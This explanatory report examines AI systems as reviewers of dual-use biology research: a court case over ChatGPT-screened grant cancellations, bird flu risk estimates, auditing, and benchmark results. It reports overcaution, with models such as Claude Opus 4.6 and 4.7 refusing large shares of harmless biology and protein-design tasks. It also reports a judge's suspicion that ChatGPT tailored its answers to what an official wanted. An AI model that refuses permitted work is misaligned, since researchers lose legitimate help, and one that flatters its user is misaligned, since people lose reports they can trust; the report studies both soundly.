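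The answers went into spreadsheets for Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald objected that some of the explanations showed no connection with DEI and asked DOGE to spare those grants. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. In early April the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, including some that the agency's own staff had flagged. In May 2026 Judge McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

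The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, not its own. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", PBS reports. Her ruling partly answers the worry that officials and developers could each blame the other for an AI system's decisions. The court held the government responsible, although this took 13 months and a lawsuit.

McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answer Fox wanted and produced reasons to match. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the wording of the question alone explains much of the output. Almost any work on history or culture can be read as relating "at all" to diversity. In biology, a model could reasonably answer yes if it were asked whether engineering bacteria to make insulin relates at all to gain-of-function research. If it were asked instead whether experts would expect the project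 to have one of the policy's seven outcomes with a non-trivial likelihood, it should answer no. An official could therefore widen or narrow the review of a whole field by rewording the question.

### Who controls an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer isn't subject to some of the professional pressures that human reviewers face, such as needing the next grant or meeting the applicant at a conference. But the humanities case shows how influence can move to the person who writes the AI's instructions, and other people can control the review too.

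Whoever chooses an AI reviewer's training examples can pass on old biases without stating them. Suppose NIH trained a system on its past decisions and labelled the 2016 coronavirus project as correctly exempt from the pause. Even if its written instructions were neutral, the system might learn that adding one gene from a restricted virus is usually acceptable, or that a laboratory's reputation counts in its favour. Relabelling that one case wouldn't help much if dozens of others followed the same reasoning, and someone would still have to decide which past decisions were mistakes.

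Setting the threshold for committee review gives similar power with less effort. If a system scores 2,000 proposals for danger from 0 to 100, and 60 score above 80 and 400 above 50, lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 sends 340 more proposals to the committee. An official who disliked a field could lower the threshold to slow it down, and one who wanted its grants to move quickly could raise it. Both could truthfully say that they hadn't changed the AI's assessment of any proposal.

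Buyers also influence AI reviewers. A university that must choose its own could try several on old proposals and pick the one that caused the least delay. Suppliers would notice which products sold, so they would have a reason to make lenient systems even if no one asked for them. A single federal purchase would prevent this but give one agency control over every applicant's reviewer. It would probably be best for one body to buy the system and another, with no grants to defend, to set its threshold.

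AI companies also have interests in biology policy. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models to life-science researchers, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. These companies benefit when biological research expands, and when governments regulate dangerous laboratory work but not software, as the 2026 policy mostly does. If a laboratory used a company's model to design an agent, the university might use the same company's AI reviewer to screen the proposal to make it. A human reviewer with that connection would have to step aside, but the policy has no equivalent rule for software suppliers.

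Commercial interest can favour strictness as well as leniency. A company that fears blame for a biological attack may train its models to respond cautiously to anything involving pathogens, and a reviewer built on such a model could delay ordinary vaccine research. No company is known to have deliberately biased a model's judgments of dual-use proposals in either direction, but outsiders have had little to examine because no public body is known to rely on an AI reviewer for this work.

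### Publishing and testing the instructions

The best reason to prefer these influences to those on a committee is that people can inspect them. An agency can publish an AI reviewer's instructions, record every change to them and name the official who made it, but it has no such record of a dozen virologists' unspoken assumptions. The exact question that Fox put to ChatGPT is now in a court ruling, where readers can see what was wrong with it. Critics are still arguing about what Lambert meant by "technically" nearly ten years after the coronavirus review.

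AI review is also easier to test for bias. An auditor could take 200 proposals, change only the name of the university or the country, and run both versions through the system. If proposals from famous laboratories passed more often than otherwise identical ones from obscure laboratories, that would be direct evidence of favouritism. The same method could show whether a new instruction to the system mostly affected one field or one set of institutions. Testing a committee this way would be slow, and members would soon recognise the duplicates.

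In practice, agencies haven't volunteered this information. The public learned of Fox's question through litigation and of the terms NIH flags from NIH staff. Committees can be at least partly scrutinised. U.S. Right to Know obtained the 2016 emails because officials had discussed the project in writing, and the mpox approval came to light partly because a biosafety committee had kept minutes. An AI reviewer with secret instructions could be harder to scrutinise than either group, since it has no colleagues who might object in an email or talk to a reporter.

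Published instructions also don't fully determine the result, because two models can apply the same sentence differently, and a supplier's update can change how a model applies it. Auditors would therefore need access to the exact version in use and would have to repeat their tests after each update. Full publication would also let applicants write their proposals to suit the instructions, much as NIH's applicants learned to avoid "diverse". An agency could publish the general standard and show the detailed instructions and threshold only to independent auditors, but the public would then have to trust whoever appointed the auditors.

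The case for AI as a defence against capture depends on rules that don't yet exist. These would require disclosure of the review standard, a permanent log of changes, and auditors independent of both the funder and the supplier. With those rules, favouritism should be easier to find in an AI reviewer than in a committee. Auditors could test for it by swapping names on proposals, but to find out whether a system is too lenient or too strict with everyone, they would have to know which proposals should have passed.

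## What would count as a correct decision

Nobody has a list of the proposals that should have passed, and epidemics caused by research are too rare to supply one. Suppose a laboratory doing a certain kind of flu research has a 0.01% chance each year of starting a pandemic, the low end of one published estimate. Ruling out a risk that high with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026), 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals as of 2017, and that many laboratories would need more than 2,000 years to supply the evidence.

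Blocked projects have no outcomes to judge, and the outcomes of approved projects are misleading because reviewers often attach conditions. If a project ends safely after a committee demanded stronger containment, either the work was harmless anyway or the containment prevented harm. An AI system trained on such records could learn to classify similar projects as safe and omit the conditions that made them safe.

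Even a known outcome is weak evidence about whether a single decision was correct. A committee that accepts a one-in-a-million risk for a large benefit may have decided well even if the accident happens, and a reckless study may end without an accident by luck. Reviewers therefore have to rely on estimates of risk, but the best-known estimates for one kind of research differ by a factor of about 40 million.

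### The bird flu risk estimates

Two months into the October 2014 pause on funding for risky flu and coronavirus research, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, defended the pause and showed how to put numbers on the danger. They multiplied three quantities:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths in the resulting pandemic

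One estimate of the risk that a laboratory starts a pandemic multiplies the chance that a worker is infected by the chance that the infection starts an uncontrolled outbreak. The infection rate comes from American records from 2004 to 2010 on especially dangerous agents. Workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four containment levels, caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. The true rate must be higher, since the 2,044 includes laboratories at other levels. One simulation gave a 10–20% chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak, and simpler models gave 5–60%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

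For the third, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected. They reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The 2 million appears to be a mistake, because their lowest inputs give about 17 million, which is also consistent with the expected toll of 2,000. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis (Selgelid, 2016), quotes the 2 million figure. An AI reviewer could easily catch such a mistake by redoing the calculation, but it could also repeat it if it had only learned what the literature contains.

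Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu work had started the argument, replied in January 2015. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the same American records but pointed out that none of the infections involved a virus. That suggested a rate below one per 70,000 people with access per year. He then lowered it to reflect the precautions at his own laboratory:

- **Infection.** He divided by 10 for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs, by about 3 for vaccination and by 5 for prompt antiviral treatment. For the ten people with access, this came to less than one infection in a million years.
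- **Spread.** He began with the same 5–60%. He divided by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would give off less virus, by 100 again because quarantine would cut their contacts from about 100 to one or none, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people.

He multiplied the factors and concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker far less often than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

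| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | At least 0.2% | Below 0.0001% | 2,000 times |
| Spread from an infected worker | 5–60% | Below 0.00025–0.003% | 20,000 times |
| Both, per laboratory-year | 0.01–0.1% | Below 1 in 33 billion | 40 million times |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 2 million–1.4 billion | No figure, but calls these unrealistic | Unknown |

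On these figures, onward spread causes most of the gap. But Lipsitch and Inglesby also cite NIAID's laboratories, where workers caught three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. That is 100,000 times Fouchier's rate per person, and using that rate would make infection the larger disagreement. Either way, much of the gap comes from three round numbers in Fouchier's calculation, the 10 for equipment and training and the two 100s. Without them, his answer would be once in 330,000 years.

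In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 "arbitrary". They calculated that vaccines and antivirals would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if someone noticed the infection early. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some protection twice, since many of the workers in the American records already had vaccines and treatment. A laboratory's equipment also can't protect people once dangerous material has left for another laboratory. In three recent incidents at the CDC, staff had moved such material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless or didn't know what it contained.

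Multiplying the safeguards' risk reductions together also wrongly assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and quarantine cuts spread 100-fold in the other nine. The average reduction is then only about ninefold, because the unnoticed infection accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. A worker whose infection goes unnoticed would also miss out on prompt antiviral treatment, so one failure defeats two safeguards.

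In his *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (April 2015), Fouchier conceded that the factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines weren't readily available for some bird flu viruses, and that biosafety measures can't stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. But he noted that the CDC incidents had infected nobody, and he still considered the risk negligible.

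His estimate is probably too low by several orders of magnitude. The other estimate may be too high for a laboratory as careful as his, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a full assessment should give some credit for extra precautions. There is little direct evidence on spread. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that the American records include 11 laboratory infections at all containment levels, none of which passed to a second person. But none involved a virus, so they are weak evidence about flu. Even 11 flu infections without spread would have been compatible with a 20% chance of spread per infection. SARS caused laboratory-associated outbreaks in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

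### The Gryphon assessment and later estimates

Both sides had taken a position on the research before they made their calculations, and Fouchier's own work was at stake. NIH therefore commissioned an independent assessment of risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, and a separate ethical analysis (NSABB, 2016). Gryphon had eight months to study research on flu and coronaviruses.

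Gryphon's analysis never produced a firm figure for absolute risk. Human error was the main source of danger, and almost nobody had measured it in biology laboratories. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), two of Gryphon's analysts, recall finding only one source of direct measurements, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians. For everything else, they borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. In one scenario, they estimated that a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an exhaust fan's alarm than the fan was to fail.

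Gryphon instead compared research on modified viruses with research on natural ones. Using a ratio removes the need for much of the missing data. If a modified virus is twice as likely as the original to escape local control, and would then kill five times as many people, its risk is ten times as great at any accident rate, as long as the rate is the same for both. A committee can learn from this ratio that the modified virus needs better precautions, but not whether the risk rose from one in a billion to one in 100 million or from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

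Gryphon Scientific's draft report included an illustration of absolute risk, which Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015). Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years. If three had gone unreported, the laboratories might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz found it hard to believe that there had been no infections, because a worker with mild flu would probably blame a family member or a crowded train.

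Klotz then used Gryphon's numbers to estimate the risk from airborne bird flu research. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.15% a year, which stricter containment reduces to 0.0045%. Gryphon gave each infection a 0.4% chance of leading to a pandemic, so the estimate is about one pandemic in 5.6 million laboratory-years. If a pandemic killed about 90 million people, the expected toll would be 16.4 deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz suspected that the 0.4% was 50 times too low, which would raise the toll to 820. Gryphon calculated the 0.4% for seasonal flu, and it falls between the ranges that Fouchier and his critics used for the chance of spread.

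Later work has mostly recombined these figures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reads Gryphon's report as implying a 0.002–0.1% annual chance of a pandemic from accidents in the United States. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place there, to get 0.016–0.8% a year worldwide. The doubling is the least certain step, since Selgelid notes that misuse depends on the unpredictable actions of malicious people and may be impossible to estimate with confidence.

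The 2026 modelling paper stresses that small risks add up. If each laboratory had a 0.01–0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year, 14 laboratories working for ten years would have a 1.4–13% chance of starting one. A committee that reviews one proposal at a time could reasonably approve each of them without anyone having decided that the combined risk was acceptable.

### What the research has yielded

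Estimates of benefit are even less developed. GAO reviewed 11 journal pieces and a handful of policy reports on research that could make pathogens more harmful to people, and interviewed eight experts about it. Seven of them agreed that the research had advanced knowledge, although one called the advances incremental. According to the literature, it showed that bird flu could become able to spread through the air between mammals and that some bat coronaviruses can infect human cells.

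The experts split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One supporter said it had let scientists quickly grow the COVID-19 virus in cells to test whether a vaccine worked. An opponent replied that companies develop medicines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a dangerous mutation discovered in a laboratory will ever appear outside one. The disagreement is partly about what counts as helping. Some of the sources GAO reviewed credit the research with adding to the general knowledge that later vaccines draw on, while others count only products that came directly from it. A human or AI reviewer would score the same study very differently under these two rules.

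The record of harm is also disputed. Neither the written sources nor seven of the eight experts identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research. The eighth expert told GAO that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". If that expert is right, the harm from that one event outweighs every claimed benefit. To train an AI reviewer to predict harm, someone would have to label the pandemic as caused by research or not, and that person's choice would largely determine what the system learned.

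Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that a study's benefits should be measured against what the same money could achieve elsewhere. If a safer flu project would produce nearly as much useful knowledge, the dangerous one should get credit only for the additional knowledge it would produce. Funders already compare grants this way, but a reviewer can't do it from one proposal, because the alternatives are in other proposals or don't exist yet. An AI system that could search thousands of proposals might find safer alternatives that a university committee wouldn't see.

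Risk and benefit can also depend on the same uncertain fact. Lipsitch and Inglesby imagine that only a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets would be dangerous in people. That would cut the risk of the research to a quarter, but health officials who used the results to identify threatening wild viruses would pursue the wrong ones at least three times out of four. Fouchier had argued that his virus would probably spread poorly between people and that the work was still valuable for public health. A careful reviewer would check that an applicant makes the same assumption when assessing both risk and benefit, a task that suits an AI system well.

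### Substitutes for a true answer

Because outcomes can't settle most cases, anyone who builds or tests an AI reviewer has to choose something else to call correct.

Expert consensus is the obvious standard for a correct decision, and the 2026 policy already refers to what experts would generally expect, but consensus is hard to define when experts are far apart. In the bird flu dispute, the upper estimates were one pandemic in 1,000 laboratory-years and one in 33 billion. Their ordinary average is about one in 2,000, while their geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about one in 6 million. An AI trained on the ordinary average would treat the research as alarming, and one trained on the geometric mean might pass it, although both learned from the same two experts. A system trained to predict the spread of expert opinion as well as its middle could at least warn a committee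 that the experts would disagree.

Past decisions are easier to collect in principle, but an AI that matches them will also match their errors. Suppose a file of 1,000 old decisions contains 20 mistakes. An AI reviewer that judged every case correctly would agree with the file 98% of the time, while one that repeated the mistakes would agree 100%. A university that used agreement as its test would choose the worse system. The cases where the AI and the committee differ are therefore the most valuable, and someone needs to re-examine them without knowing which decision was the AI's.

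The policy's text is a firmer standard where its meaning is clear. A group of lawyers and biologists could invent 200 proposals, agree on the right classification for each and grade an AI against their answers. On unclear cases, the AI would learn that group's reading of phrases such as "non-trivial likelihood". It would also learn nothing about dangers the policy omits, as Europe's export list omitted H7N9.

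Forecasts of nearer events are the only substitute that could show the experts, the committees and the AI to be wrong together. Pandemics are too rare for this, but spills, exposures and equipment failures are not. The American records that yielded 11 infections also contained 639 reports of possible releases, according to Merler and colleagues. A reviewer could state the chance that a project will have a reportable incident within two years, and an auditor could later calculate a Brier score:

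score = (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the incident happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Over many projects, a reviewer gets the best average by giving honest probabilities. The method fails for the rarest disasters, because a system that always put the chance of a pandemic at zero would have a perfect score until one occurred.

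An AI graded on incident reports would learn which institutions report more incidents, as well as which projects are dangerous. If one university records every torn glove and another records almost nothing, the AI will rate the careful university as more dangerous. A correct warning can also look wrong, because a committee that believes it will add precautions, and the incident may then never happen. To judge the warning, auditors would have to record what the committee did and compare similar projects.

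Ritterson and Casagrande wrote in 2017 that the United States had no standard, comprehensive system for tracking incidents and near misses in high-containment laboratories. They suggested aviation as a model. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same error. The government then set up a no-fault system for reporting mistakes, and by 2017 the accident rate had fallen to about a third of its early-1970s level, though other improvements surely contributed. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and incident tracking. NIH's draft rule that universities must post every incident report would supply some of the data, but public posting may discourage the honest reporting that a no-fault system encourages.

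### Facts and values

Better forecasts would narrow the dispute about bird flu research without necessarily ending it. Suppose Congress decided that no laboratory may expose the public to more than one expected death a year. The research fails by Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of at least 2,000 deaths, and by Klotz's estimate of 16.4. It passes by Fouchier's, which comes to less than 0.003 deaths even if a pandemic would kill 90 million people. The decision then depends on the facts, so an AI that predicted infection and spread more accurately could change it. If the limit were 100 deaths, the research would also pass by Klotz's estimate, with no change in the virus or the laboratory.

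Nobody has set such a limit. Rocco Casagrande, who led the Gryphon study, told a National Academies meeting that much of the disagreement seemed to come from different views of the acceptable baseline risk. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016), he asks whether it makes sense to stop funding work on a modified virus while funding work on a more dangerous natural one. Gryphon had used the 1918 flu virus as a rough ceiling, partly because few people were then proposing to stop research on it. But when the analysts accounted for immunity people had acquired since 1918, that virus was no longer the most dangerous natural strain. Casagrande concluded that the only sensible benchmarks would be agreed maximum risks for each level of containment.

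Each side already uses its own benchmark. Fouchier compares the laboratory with nature, which has produced a flu pandemic about every 30 years, and finds the added risk tiny. Klotz compares it with medical research, where no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 16 people a year. More data can't show which comparison is right. Fouchier's counts a death from a laboratory accident the same as any other flu death, while Klotz's holds scientists to a stricter standard for deaths they cause.

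A single expected total also does not show who bears the risk. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) lists justice and the global distribution of risks and benefits among the issues in the debate. A university gains grants and publications from a successful study, and patients in rich countries may get any resulting vaccine first. An escaped virus could kill people in countries whose governments did not know about the project and whose hospitals are least able to cope. Two studies with the same expected deaths and benefits could therefore differ greatly in fairness.

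An AI system that learns only from approvals and rejections mixes up committees' factual judgments with their tolerance for risk. If committees approved a risky study to develop a tuberculosis test, the system can't tell whether they thought an escape was unlikely or thought the test was worth the danger. It will learn some average of their risk tolerance and apply it to every later proposal, although no official chose that level. To avoid this, the system could give separate estimates, with ranges, of the chance of a laboratory infection, the likely number of further cases and the number of patients the test would help. The committee would then have to state how much risk it accepts for that benefit, and on whose behalf. If the study later went badly, investigators could see whether the forecast or the committee's risk tolerance was at fault.

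## How well AI models judge dual-use research

No published study seems to have given an AI system real dual-use proposals and compared its answers with decisions that experts had agreed were right. Researchers have tested AI on finished papers, invented biology tasks, ethics applications and grant proposals. AI companies also run automatic safeguards that control which biology questions their products answer, and several groups have measured the safeguards' error rates. Nearly all the results are for models whose makers have since released stronger ones.

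### A screen of 52,713 preprints

In the most direct test so far, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, screened 52,713 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2024 and 2025, all from bioRxiv, the main preprint site for biology. A simple program first searched the titles and abstracts for terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and kept 2,361 papers (4.5%). GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these on 17 criteria. Nine covered DURC outcomes such as resistance to treatment, three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five covered how much sensitive practical detail the abstract gave away.

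The scores ran from 0, for no evidence of concern, to 5, for explicit evidence. GPT-4.1 scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers averaged the results. They flagged any paper that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion. This flagged 232 papers: 142 for pandemic potential, 114 for DURC outcomes and 53 for practical detail. Thirteen were flagged for all three. If the other 1,361 papers were similar, the method would flag about 550 in total, or 1% of all the preprints. A small team of experts could read that many.

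Nobody knows how many of the 232 flags were correct, because Sharma and colleagues had no large-scale human validation. They describe the scores as "algorithmic consensus" rather than definitive judgments of risk. The model saw only titles and abstracts, whereas an institutional review entity (IRE) would read the planned methods, where much of the danger usually lies.

The instructions given to GPT-4.1 suggest that it flagged papers generously. They include a worked example about a study of how bird flu strains from a human, a cow and a mountain lion spread between hamsters. Nothing in the study's title suggests that anyone modified the strains, but the sample answer gives it 3 out of 5 for enhancement, enough for a flag, because comparing how strains spread "implies adaptation potential". Such a flag might be useful to someone looking for sensitive information in published papers. But under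 the 2026 policy, where the test is whether research could increase an agent's transmissibility, the same reasoning would raise false alarms about ordinary work on natural viruses.

By contrast, the keyword search can drop dangerous papers before the language model reviews them. The published list of agents doesn't include the tuberculosis bacterium, so a paper from the tuberculosis study would reach GPT-4.1 only if its title or abstract contained another listed term. Losses at the two stages also compound. If a keyword search keeps 80% of the dangerous papers and a model flags 95% of those, the screen finds only 76%.

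Sharma and colleagues checked the search by scoring 500 random papers it had dropped. These averaged 0.02, compared with 0.001 for 500 papers from a site that mostly hosts physics, mathematics and computer science. The low scores show that the search wasn't dropping large numbers of dangerous papers, but they can't rule out a few serious misses. If 100 of the roughly 50,000 dropped papers had been dropped wrongly, a random sample of 500 would contain only about one of them.

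The choice of keywords can matter more than the choice of model. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) used three keyword lists to remove risky papers from a large collection of coronavirus research. The narrowest list removed 0.46% of the papers and the broadest removed 70.40%. A university buying an AI reviewer that includes a keyword filter would need to see the keyword list as well as the model's test results.

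### Scores from two models, and from one model three times

Sharma and colleagues also ran the 1,000 papers through gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its scores averaged 0.19 out of 5 across the 17 criteria, while GPT-4.1's averaged 1.16, about six times as high. Both models passed two easy tests, since their averages were far below the 2.5 that random scoring would give and above the averages for the comparison papers.

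The gap resembles the level noise among human judges, some of whom are harsher than others. The models may still have agreed about which papers were worse. An agency could adjust for the gap by setting a separate threshold for each model, but it would need cases with known answers to choose those thresholds. If it switched from one model to the other and kept the threshold at 3, it could flag far fewer papers even though the research was no safer.

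The study also measured how well each model agreed with itself over the three runs, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If a model reads a set of papers twice and flags 10% each time, random flagging would make the two runs disagree on 18% of the papers. If they actually disagree on 9%, alpha is 0.5, even though they agree on 91%. Agreement on the many easy cases therefore raises alpha only a little. For scores from 0 to 5, Sharma and colleagues used a version that treats a large gap between two scores as worse than a small one.

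GPT-4.1's alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.797, depending on the criterion. By the usual convention, an alpha of at least 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one of at least 0.67 supports tentative ones. Sharma and colleagues report that eight of the 17 criteria met the lower standard and none met the higher. GPT-4.1 was least consistent in scoring whether an abstract revealed ways to make or obtain a dangerous agent, which a security reviewer would particularly want to know. The alphas for gpt-oss-120b ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, and two passed 0.80. The paper reports that ten of this model's alphas were 0.67 or above, but only five of the values it lists are that high.

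The results for single criteria are hard to use because the criteria are labelled inconsistently. The model's instructions define the sixth DURC criterion as a change in the tissues a pathogen infects, but the table of alphas labels it immune evasion. Several other criteria have similar mismatches. The overall range of alphas is unaffected, but readers can't be sure which kind of danger GPT-4.1 judged most consistently.

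These runs differed only in the order of the criteria and the model's randomness, so the variation is occasion noise. Advocates of AI decisions assume that a machine can avoid this kind of noise. Fixing the order and the settings would only hide the noise, because the score would still depend partly on an arbitrary order. Averaging several runs, as Sharma and colleagues did, is a better remedy.

People may be no more consistent than GPT-4.1. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts appraised 24 research papers about microbes and cancer, and their agreement on multiple-choice questions was low, with an alpha of 0.34. The researchers then added a model's answers to the experts' and checked whether the group's agreement fell. A model can pass that test fairly easily when the experts agree so little. The 0.34 also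 isn't directly comparable with GPT-4.1's figures, because it measures agreement between different people. A fair comparison would require one expert to score the same papers three times, some weeks apart.

### Ethics and grant applications

Tests on ethics applications use documents more like those a committee reads, but they mostly test whether a model can check that a document contains what it should. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* covers six clinical trial applications. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot 32 standard questions about the participant information sheets. Two blinded reviewers rated 77.6% of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 56.7% of ChatGPT's and 45.2% of Copilot's. Claude also invented the least information and found the most departures from official guidance. All three systems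 are from an earlier generation, so the ranking is out of date, but the gap of more than 30 points between Claude and Copilot shows how much a committee's results could depend on which system it chose.

*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract the points an ethics board needs from mock Japanese documents for a clinical study. GPT-4o, which has since been superseded, got the study design right every time and the research objectives 80% of the time. The task tests reading comprehension, which a dual-use reviewer also needs, for instance to notice that a risk mitigation plan omits cybersecurity. But a model could pass without being able to predict whether an experiment will produce resistant bacteria.

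AI apps sold or shared for ethics applications may lack specialized training and basic knowledge of ethics boards. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, an article about applications to ethics, biosafety and animal research committees, cites a preliminary review of 42 such apps. Only four had any training specific to ethics boards, and for one of those, that training consisted of a single approved consent form. Only five could describe what a board does, which research it typically reviews and the standard requirements for consent.

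Some developers deliberately leave review to committees. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a prototype that helps social scientists prepare their applications. It was built on Claude Sonnet 4, a model that has since been replaced, and takes 30 to 60 seconds to return a report with a risk score from 1 to 5. Grohmann, who heads a research ethics committee in Austria, opposes using AI to automate any part of the committee's oversight, partly because a model may interpret the same proposal slightly differently each time, which makes its advice hard to document and audit. Grohmann acknowledges that human reviewers vary too.

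*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses a design that would suit dual-use review better. The researchers planted known kinds of flaws in six proposals to EPSRC, the main British funder of engineering and physical sciences, so they knew what a reviewer should find. The models were fairly reliable at detecting when a proposal no longer matched the funding call, but largely missed changes that made proposals less clear. All the models were versions of GPT-OSS, the family that includes the more lenient model in the preprint study. Six proposals from one institution are too few for precise detection rates, and some of the planted flaws were cruder than real ones, so the models might find even fewer in practice. A dual-use version of the study could change one detail in a harmless proposal so that the work would produce a listed outcome.

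### Biology safeguards on public models

AI companies already make a kind of dual-use decision automatically whenever someone asks one of their models about biology. The company usually trains the model to decline dangerous requests and runs a separate filter that can block a request before the model reads it or block the answer afterwards. Companies added stronger protections as models became more capable. Anthropic, for example, concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons.

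An AI model's refusal to answer a question resembles a reviewer's flag. Refusing a harmless question is a false alarm, and answering a dangerous one is a miss. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent biological catastrophes, measured both in *BioTIER*. Fifteen experts wrote 542 questions, including 398 that models should refuse to answer for ordinary users and 144 that they should answer for anyone. The team asked each of 52 models every question ten times.

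Most of the models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but many also answered most of the dangerous ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the dangerous questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, 96.4%, but it also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth of them. The harmless questions that models refused were mostly on topics close to dangerous ones, such as general virology or biosafety, rather than ordinary biology. This matters for an AI reviewer because the proposals that most need its judgment are all on such topics.

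A test with closely matched questions found more false alarms. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three protein design tasks. Each set repeated the same kind of task with a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. They called these levels benign, borderline and dual-use. Some of the results were:

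| Model | Refused benign tasks | Refused dual-use tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 30 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 67 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 79 points |

The last column shows how well a model separates the two groups. Written as a fraction, this measure is known as Youden's J. A model that refused everything would score zero. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use task, so Opus 4.7 caught nothing extra, and it raised more than twice as many false alarms. Grok 4.20 separated the groups best but let through 18% of the dual-use tasks. The measure treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so an agency more worried about misses could reasonably prefer Opus 4.6.

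In one borderline task, the model had to design a protein that would bind to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, a common step in developing drugs and tests. The Claude models refused every borderline task of this kind. A committee would probably consider most such work routine. Even the dual-use tasks described legitimate research, so refusing all of them would be a poor result for a reviewer, though it may be sensible for a public chatbot.

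The same models performed very differently on the two tests. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 each answered about 98% or more of the harmless questions in BioTIER, but refused 58% and 92%, respectively, of the benign tasks in RefusalBench. This is most likely because BioTIER's harmless questions were mostly short and conceptual, while RefusalBench's tasks required detailed design work. These tests have long differed in the questions they use. Noever and McKee (2025) found in *Forbidden Science* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of their questions, but 86% of those concerned controlled drugs. A published false-alarm rate is therefore of little use to a biosafety committee unless the test resembled the proposals the committee reviews.

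Before they built their test, Weidener and colleagues had seen one company's model give a useful answer to a routine question that another company's model flatly refused in the same week. In automated research, where a model carries out a long series of steps, a single refusal can stop the whole project. They cite a test of protein design tools in which three of six leading models refused every task. The RefusalBench team works for a company that applies AI to science, so it has a commercial interest in fewer refusals. SecureBio, which has no obvious interest of that kind, also found that the strictest models refused harmless questions.

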